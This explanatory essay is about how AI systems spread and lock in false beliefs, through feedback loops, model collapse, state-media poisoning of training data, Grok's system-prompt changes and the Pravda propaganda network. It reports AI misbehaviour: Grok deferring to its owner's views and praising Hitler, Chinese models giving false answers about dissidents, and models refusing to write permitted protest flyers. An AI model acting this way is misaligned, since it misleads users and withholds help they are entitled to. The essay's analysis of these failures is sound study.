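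*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends connecting models to reliable documents rather than polling more models. Documents can correct a mistake that all the models learned in training, but if every chatbot retrieves the same faulty page, they will all share a new mistake. The effective-number formula also applies to web pages. Ten articles rewritten from one press release count as about one independent source, so a search tool could help by tracing pages back to their origins and looking for a page that didn't rely on the release. How often this would catch an error is conjecture.

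An AI system can also use disagreement as a warning. Liu gave each problem to two models and consulted two more only if the first two disagreed. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, this method was as accurate as always consulting four models, at little more than half the cost. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time.

On graduate-level science questions, though, unanimous panels were right only 77% of the time. Some of their shared mistakes came from a convention every model had learned, such as giving an answer in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. A chatbot that told users "all four models agree" would therefore mislead some of them unless it also said how often such agreement had been wrong on similar questions.

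## When AI learns from beliefs it has shaped

AI models share mistakes partly because they learn from much of the same writing, and some of that writing now comes from AI. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells thousands of gardeners that a harmless beetle kills roses. Some of them repeat this on forums and in club newsletters. A developer collects these pages to train the next chatbot, which repeats the claim to more gardeners, though nobody has checked whether the beetle harms roses. This is a feedback loop, in which AI output shapes what people believe and those beliefs shape later AI output.

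Researchers have measured individual steps of the loop better than the whole loop. Experiments have shown that chatbots and writing assistants can change people's opinions. To measure how much AI writing reaches the web, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and the share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year. The share ranged from 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia's, to 27.5% on the least connected, which include small businesses and personal pages.

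These figures don't show how many beliefs AI has shaped and then learned from. The 24% includes a plumber who uses AI to tidy up an accurate price list, but not a gardener who types out the chatbot's claim about beetles from memory.

### How an echo can outgrow new evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how such a loop could lock in a false belief. In the model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person takes a new measurement that is right on average but has some random error. People combine their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines the estimates of all the people. The people never talk to one another.

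The AI trusts each person's estimate with weight λ1, and each person trusts the AI's estimate with weight λ2. A weight of 1 means accepting the estimate's stated precision, and a weight of 0.1 means treating the estimate as a tenth as precise as stated.

The trouble comes from double counting. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it already includes what each of them told the AI. They combine the estimate with their own measurements and report the result to the AI, which then counts the same measurements again.

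With 100 people (N = 101) and both trust weights at 0.2, one person's measurement enters the AI's estimate at 0.2 of its original weight. The AI passes it on to all 100 people, who each give it a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When they all report back, the AI multiplies each report's weight by 0.2 again, and the total is 100 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.8. The measurement's weight in the AI's estimate has quadrupled without any new evidence. In general, each pass through the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)λ1λ2.

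| Both trust weights, with 100 people | Weight of old evidence after one trip | After five trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | × 0.25 | × 0.001 |
| 0.1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 0.15 | × 2.25 | × 58 |
| 0.2 | × 4 | × 1,024 |

New measurements arrive at a steady rate. If the multiplier is below 1, the echoes fade, the new measurements outweigh them, and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes outgrow the new measurements, and people become increasingly certain of a value that depends mostly on the earliest evidence. In numerical runs by Qiu and colleagues, beliefs converged on the truth when the multiplier was 0.9 and settled on a false value every time when it was 1.1. With 100 people, the multiplier exceeds 1 if the two trust weights are equal and above 0.1.

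"False" here means not exactly right, and the error may be tiny. With trust weights of 0.2, the model's equations imply that about three-quarters of the final belief comes from the first two rounds. If people's errors are independent, 100 people over two rounds already provide a good estimate, and the final belief would typically miss the truth by only about 6% of the usual error in a single measurement.

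The danger is much greater if the early evidence has a shared fault, as when textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes. Suppose every measurement in the first two rounds is too high by the same amount, and all later ones are sound. About three-quarters of that error would remain in the belief permanently. If people had averaged their own measurements instead, only 2% of it would remain after 100 rounds.

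An AI with millions of users doesn't necessarily exceed the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows, and developers could have an AI do the same. If the AI counted its 100 users together as a single source, λ1 would be 0.01 and the multiplier would equal λ2, so beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. The loop becomes dangerous when the AI treats people who have all consulted it as independent sources.

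### Simulated people and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words. They gave 100 AI agents, all running on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano, opinions on four debate questions, such as whether falling populations are good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", the same model with access to their opinions. On all four questions, the opinions ended up bunched near one extreme.

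Some of this convergence came from the instructions. The researchers told agents to state their updated belief in under ten words, take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex, so agents couldn't answer "it depends". The agents also received no new evidence, and the questions were mostly matters of opinion, so the simulation couldn't show a group failing to correct a factual error.

AI agents also don't reliably change their minds as people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. None of the models reproduced the participants' initial views. When the models had to start from views they had generated themselves, none reproduced the way the participants' views changed either.

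Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted conversations as diverse if two concepts picked at random were usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts to do with morality, politics or religion.

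If the loop narrows what people think about, diversity should fall over time, and faster after each new version of ChatGPT. The results were mixed. Over the year, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could test, although on another measure it turned upwards at one of them. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

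A downturn at a version change is suggestive because most other influences change gradually. But new versions differ in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. People may also discuss fewer topics because they have learned what a chatbot is good for, and this narrowing doesn't mean they believe anything false. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest a browser extension that would alter chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users.

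A more direct test would follow a false claim that first appeared in one chatbot's output. Researchers could count how many people repeated it online and then check whether later models had learned it. None of these studies has traced a single error through that whole loop.

### When an AI averages what people believe

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model the loop differently. (Acemoglu and one of these colleagues, Ozdaglar, also worked on the model in which good AI advice reduces shared knowledge.) Each person starts with one piece of evidence. In every round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to. An AI also takes an average of what people believe and feeds it back to them:

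AI's next output = ρ × its last output + (1 − ρ) × the average of current beliefs, weighted by α

Person's next belief = (1 − β) × the average of those they listen to + β × the AI's last output

The training weights, α, describe how much each person's beliefs count in the AI's training data. Reliance, β, is how much people depend on the AI. The refresh parameter, ρ, is higher for an AI that updates more slowly.

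Suppose Maria thinks a disease affects 60 people in 1,000, and Tom thinks it affects 40. They trust each other equally, so without an AI each would have half the influence and they would settle on 50. Now add an AI whose training weights are 0.9 for Maria and 0.1 for Tom, perhaps because she posts nine times as much online. Let β and ρ both be 0.5.

Maria and Tom talk and both move to 50. Meanwhile, the AI learns from their original beliefs and gets 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40, or 58. In the next round, Maria and Tom each average their shared 50 with the AI's 58 and get 54. The AI averages its last output, 58, with their current belief, 50, and also gets 54. All three now agree, so their beliefs stop changing. Since 54 is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40, Maria has 70% of the influence and Tom 30%, although neither decided to trust her more.

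The paper's main result is about speed and concerns a more lopsided society than this one. Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Even without an AI, the majority then has about 76% of the influence on the final belief, more than its two-thirds share of the population. A developer wants to choose training weights that bring the final belief closer to the average of everyone's original evidence, but doesn't know exactly how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the AI.

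Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI refreshes faster than a certain threshold, no range of training weights improves the final belief in every case the developer has to consider. If it refreshes more slowly, some range does. A fast AI keeps learning from beliefs that already lean towards the majority, and strengthens that lean.

An AI that updates slowly does better because its first output averages what people thought before they talked. If it hardly updated, everyone would end up with that first average. If the training weights also matched the true sizes of the groups, the average would weight everyone's original evidence fairly.

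Slow refreshing doesn't help if the training weights are badly wrong. In Maria and Tom's case, slowing the refresh by raising ρ to 0.9 would increase Maria's influence to 83%, while lowering ρ to 0.1 would reduce it to 64%. Their conversation was fair but the AI's first output was not, so the result got worse the longer that output lasted. When both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice as large, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the final belief worse. Deliberately favouring the minority is also risky. When people rely on the AI only a little, favouring the minority helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low or high levels.

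### One AI or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with local ones that each cover one topic. Suppose people on the coast know about fish and people inland know about soil. The local AI for fish learns only from people on the coast, and the local AI for soil learns only from people inland. In the model, these local AIs always do better than having no AI. Replacing them with one global AI makes the final belief worse on at least one topic, because the global AI uses the same training weights for both topics and so can't favour the coast on fish and inland on soil.

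This is a reason to keep specialist sources, but two of the model's assumptions make the case for them look stronger than it is. First, the global AI has to use the same training weights for every topic, whereas a developer could train one large AI to give more weight to doctors on medicine and to mechanics on cars. Second, the model treats people who know nothing about a topic as believing the answer is zero. Any weight on inland people therefore pulls the estimate for fish towards zero, when in reality most of them would say nothing about fish.

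### What new evidence would change

Nobody in this second model gets new evidence after the start, so the best an AI can do is preserve what people knew at first. That makes a slow AI look safer than it would be in a community that was discovering its own mistake. Suppose a new trial shows that a popular treatment doesn't work, and everyone immediately accepts the result. An AI with ρ at 0.5 would move halfway to the new belief in one round, but an AI with ρ at 0.9 would take seven rounds, and in the meantime it might persuade people who relied on it to believe in the treatment again.

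People in the lock-in model keep observing the world, and anyone who averaged only their own measurements would eventually find the truth, even while the shared belief stayed wrong. (The theorem as printed uses the symbol for these private averages, but its proof concerns the combined beliefs.) Their measurements don't correct the shared belief because people never notice that the AI is repeating their own reports back to them. No one in the model does what Robert Wood did when he exposed N-rays by trusting his own failure to see them over the reports of others.

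AI search can bring in evidence much faster than retraining, since a chatbot can report a trial result on the day it is published. In the second model's terms, search is a very fast refresh and carries the same risks, but it also brings in new evidence, which that model leaves out. Whether search does more good than harm depends on whether the chatbot finds the trial or a page repeating what an older chatbot said. Figures from Visokay and colleagues suggest that a search tool that favours well-connected sites will retrieve less AI-generated text, though such sites can be wrong too.

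An AI can also get evidence that doesn't come from users by reasoning, as when it checks a proof or runs a program. Qiu and colleagues accept that such abilities, along with people's own fact-checking, work against lock-in, but they leave open whether these outweigh the pressures toward it. Reasoning should help most in subjects where a computer can check the answer. It would help much less with a question such as who shelled a monastery, because if the AI reasons from a claim that users are repeating back to it, its conclusion still depends on that claim.

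### Can AI learn to ignore an echo?

The lock-in model would behave very differently if the AI recognised evidence it had already counted. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to do this in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. The models read reports along with a record of which reports were based on which others. After eight repetitions of the same evidence, their confidence had drifted 89% to 91% less than that of models with ordinary training on the same task. They still responded to new evidence, so they had not learned to ignore everything.

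However, counting each source only once is too crude. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four current models yes-or-no questions with six reports each, three from each of two sources. Every report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source should raise the probability of an answer from 50% to 65% if they are copies, the same as a single report would, and to 86% if their errors are independent. Many real cases fall in between, as when three journalists attend the same briefing but take their own notes.

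The researchers then told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent, but improved them when the reports were copies.

The models in both experiments were told how the reports were related, information that web pages seldom provide. A person who picked up a belief from a chatbot months ago may not remember where it came from. AI may also be especially receptive to claims that came from AI in the first place. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a September 2026 paper, reports that models adopt an outside error more often when it is the wrong answer they already found plausible. Text from an earlier, similar model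 would probably contain many errors of that kind.

### False claims that return in new articles

Errors can also return without retraining, when AI writers use one another's articles as sources. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this with four models and twelve facts, such as where NASA had held a briefing. The models wrote short articles over five rounds from a mix of true and false accounts. From the third round on, half of the writers also received articles from the previous round, while the others received more outside material instead.

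| Final articles, out of 96 | With outside material only | With earlier AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| Explicitly rejected it | 15 | 18 |

The writers who could see earlier articles repeated the false claims slightly more often but endorsed them less. A typical sentence was "Most community posts place the event in Houston", although the event, a briefing, was in Washington. This sentence only reports what others wrote, but it still passes on the false location without any evidence for it. A chatbot does much the same when it answers only that most experts agree.

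The increase from 85 to 92 is weak evidence that returning articles make errors spread. Six of the seven extra cases came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. The outside material also contained three false accounts for every true one, so false claims were very common in both groups. In a second experiment, Liu removed the false details from some of the earlier articles, but across the twelve facts the next articles repeated the errors about as often as before. The writers could still find the false details in the outside material. Removing errors from AI articles may therefore achieve little while the original false reports still circulate.

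Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, study a larger loop, in which people share information with one another and an AI retrains on the result. Let α now stand for how much errors grow when people reshare them, and δ for the share that checking or forgetting removes in each round. People get a share μ of their information from AI, and a filter removes a share κ of the AI's errors. Errors eventually die out if:

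(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

Bos and Bosi's formula doesn't support their conclusion that regulators need stronger filtering as people depend more on AI. If errors would die out without AI, then (1 − δ)α is below 1, and they also die out with any amount of AI use, even with no filter. If errors would grow without AI, the filtering needed can fall as AI use rises, because their model amplifies only what people hear from one another. With α at 1.2 and δ at 0.1, the filter would have to remove 16% of the AI's errors when people get a quarter of their information from AI, and none when they get half.

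AI can still make errors last longer in this model. With α = 1 and δ = 0.1, errors shrink by 10% a round without AI and halve in about seven rounds. If people get half their information from an unfiltered AI, and the AI draws half of each update from what people currently believe, errors shrink by only 5% a round and take almost fourteen rounds to halve. Segregated networks also make errors last longer. The model therefore gives more reason to think that AI could delay corrections than that it could make errors grow without limit.

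### Model collapse and the supply of human writing

Model collapse is a decline in the quality of AI models that train on the output of earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) traces it to three kinds of error that build up over generations of models. A limited sample of text misses rare things, a model can't represent everything in the sample, and training doesn't find the best version of the model.

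The first of these matters most for correcting false beliefs, because when almost everyone is wrong, the correct view is rare. If one text in a hundred expresses a view, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on a sample without the view can't pass it on to the next model.

Researchers no longer think collapse is inevitable, partly because developers can keep the original human writing. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes earlier work in which models avoided collapse when researchers kept real data alongside AI-generated data. Checking AI-generated data also helps. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on AI-generated data that had passed a check did much better than models trained on unchecked data, and sometimes better than models trained on the full set of human writing. Developers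 can therefore use a lot of AI text safely if they have a good way to check it.

The remaining disagreements are partly about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions vary, and counts a model as collapsed if it makes significantly more errors than it would after training on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model could collapse and still be useful. *SynthSentry* points out that the known remedies work only for developers who control the loop, know which model produced the text, or have labels for their data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that selection can also backfire, because organisations that each filter their own small, isolated collections lose the variety that repeated training needs.

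Avoiding model collapse would not necessarily prevent lock-in. The usual remedy for collapse is to keep adding human writing, on the assumption that it brings in something new. But a developer who removed every AI-written page from the training data would still keep the gardener's post about the beetle, because a person wrote it. To weaken the feedback, the developer would have to give more weight to reports from people who had examined their roses than to posts repeating what people had heard, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them.

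## Who can block or steer a correction

Nobody gains much from a false belief about beetles and roses, so a developer who discovered that mistake would probably fix it. Other errors have powerful defenders. For about thirty years, the Soviet government backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who denied that genes exist and claimed that farmers could "retrain" plants and the offspring would inherit the change.

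### Lysenko and Soviet biology

Lysenko made his name by chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring, which he said would greatly increase yields. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019) report in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* that plant scientists called for thorough testing in 1929, but in 1931 the government ordered farms to start using the method at once. By 1935 it had proved laborious, and it sometimes did harm because fewer of the treated seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies, which suited Stalin, and in 1938 he became president of the national agricultural academy. The authorities had shot 12 of its 52 members in the previous two years. In 1940 they arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, who starved to death in prison.

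Even then, biologists kept teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko. In the spring of 1948, the head of the Communist Party's science section attacked him. Lysenko complained to Stalin, and the official had to write a letter of repentance, as Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lysenkoism in Biology* describes.

That August the academy held a week-long meeting to settle the matter, and Stalin reviewed Lysenko's speech beforehand. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics or free discussion. At the end Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. The party expelled the eighth, Joseph Rapoport, who could not return to science for ten years.

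The ruling held because one authority controlled appointments, journals and teaching. *Party Control of Science*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, reproduces a resolution that removed senior biologists, closed genetics laboratories, and ordered new research plans and editorial boards. Universities and institutes dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, 66 of them professors, and officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. Biologists with evidence against Lysenko could no longer publish or teach it, and no official could safely act on it.

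Some evidence for genetics was even presented as support for Lysenko. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, told the meeting that he had used Lysenko's kind of biology. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who headed the Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful". The error therefore survived largely through preference falsification, in which people publicly misstate what they believe, and biologists needed permission to speak more than they needed convincing.

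The discovery of DNA's structure abroad in 1953 made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to non-biologists. Stalin died the same year. In 1955 more than 300 Soviet scientists, including the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, demanded an end to Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency, but Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, kept him as an adviser. Physicists had escaped a similar purge because the state needed nuclear weapons, and from 1956 some of their institutes hosted genetics laboratories. Genetics returned to the curriculum only after Khrushchev fell in October 1964, and an unspoken ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

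Reports of Lysenko's failures had reached Stalin, so a lack of evidence does not explain the delay. Limits on speech alone do not explain it either, since an order of silence helped calm the witch panic in Navarre, though the Inquisition had first let one of its own judges test the accusations there.

### Where someone can steer an AI system

No AI company has Stalin's power over what people may say, but developers, owners and governments can influence an AI system's answers. They can change the text it learns from, the post-training in which developers adjust its behaviour, the system prompt (instructions it receives with every conversation), or the sources it searches. An owner's policy can affect all four.

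A government can influence training data without any access to the model. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public collection of training text with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the matches in the data.

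The researchers then gave Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, extra training on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it answered Chinese-language questions more favourably to China's government than the original model did in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Commercial models showed a related pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time.

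A favourable answer isn't necessarily false, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what their models were trained on. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, but that governments now have a reason to seek it.

China also regulates its own models. Rules from 2023 require them to uphold "core socialist values", and many services must pass a security assessment before release. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered with the regulator, according to the research institute CEIAS. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models BaiChuan and DeepSeek refused 60% and 36% of them, while OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10%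 for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Unlike a refusal, a false answer like this doesn't warn users that something is missing.

Training data probably doesn't explain the whole gap. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu saw only the answers, so they could not separate the effects of post-training from those of a filter added afterwards, or prove that the rules caused either. Chinese models also differ from one another. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that a model from Alibaba clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts, whereas DeepSeek's R1 showed strong censorship.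 Counting refusals would miss answers that leave out the sensitive part.

### Grok's changing instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without approval and that Musk was not involved. The instruction limited the evidence Grok could use, even though the sources were still online.

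In May, Grok kept raising false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when nobody had asked. xAI blamed another unauthorised change, which had bypassed its review process, but did not say who made it, as Neowin notes. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

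*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that by early July, Grok had new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Grok also praised Hitler in posts that week. xAI attributed the posts to an update that had accidentally restored old instructions.

Outsiders have only xAI's word for most of this. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok often contradicted Musk on subjects such as immigration, which is evidence against the idea that he controlled what it said. But a chatbot may defer to its owner without being told to. When people asked Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI acknowledged this and added an instruction to rely on independent analysis, according to Willison (2025).

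### Propaganda written for chatbots

Outsiders can also try to steer a chatbot by publishing material for it to find. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It produced 3.6 million articles in 2024, spread across sites made to look like many separate sources. Researchers suspect its operators are writing mainly for AI systems.

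How well this works is disputed. According to Gizmodo, NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about 34% of their responses, debunked them in 48%, and gave no real answer in the rest. The next month, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues collected 416 answers from four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

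Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts and did not publish them all. In their own test, chatbots cited Pravda almost only when a question closely matched a detail that mainstream outlets had not covered. They conclude that the main problem is "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. But a data void and a deliberate campaign can occur together, and their 13 questions are too few to show how often chatbots fail in general. A year later, in the test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots debunked most foreign propaganda, while AI search summaries did worse.

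These tests mostly concern what chatbots find when they search. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, searched for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still tiny next to the roughly two billion pages the archive collects each month, and developers filter what they take from it.

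DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learned from those pages, because the training data for the large open model it used ended in December 2023. That model could reproduce an earlier article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from a different Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a model doesn't necessarily absorb material just because it is in the archive.

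### How fast companies fix errors

A company that runs a chatbot can correct an error for all its users at once, which no textbook publisher can do. The speed depends on where the error came from. The faulty July update to Grok was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A developer can also block an unreliable website from search at any time.

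Errors that a model learned in training take longer to correct. DFRLab considers full retraining the only remedy once a model has been trained on propaganda. That may be too strong, since developers can adjust a trained model, but Musk ran into a similar problem after the July posts. According to Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours working on the system prompt without success because the problem lay in the underlying model. He hoped the next model would be better.

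These examples can't show how long a typical error lasts. Millions of people could see Grok praising Hitler, and xAI had strong reasons to fix it quickly. But an answer that leaves out a dissident's arrest could go unnoticed for years.

Competition makes such omissions easier to spot. Soviet biologists had no rival academy to turn to, but someone who asks both DeepSeek and GPT-4o about Liu Xiaobo can compare the answers. The people who most need to compare them may be unable to, because China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. Rival models can also share a slant if they were trained on the same state media. In that case, asking one model the same question in two languages may reveal more than asking two models in one language.

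### What outsiders can check

Users caught Grok's February instruction because they could read its system prompt. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies that published their system prompts, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. But a system prompt doesn't show what happened in training, and readers have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

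Some developers also publish a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. This gives outsiders a standard to test against but doesn't prove that a model meets it. Developers' own test results are limited evidence too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic scored Claude at 94% for political even-handedness on a test it had designed itself.

Outside audits are more independent. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about places that permit such criticism and 34% about places that restrict it. The auditors sent the requests from Australia, so the models were applying something like foreign speech restrictions to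 people not subject to them.

The Oversight Board could not tell whether the cause was training data, deliberate restrictions or caution about users' safety. The models' explanations didn't help, because some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. Refusing to write a protest flyer is also different from withholding facts, so the audit is a better measure of whether models help dissenters than of whether they give people access to evidence.

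The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a law or request has shaped an answer. Users would then know to look elsewhere instead of assuming there was nothing to find. Audits would still have to be frequent, because companies can change a chatbot overnight. A yearly audit would probably have missed Grok's February instruction, which users found by reading the prompt.
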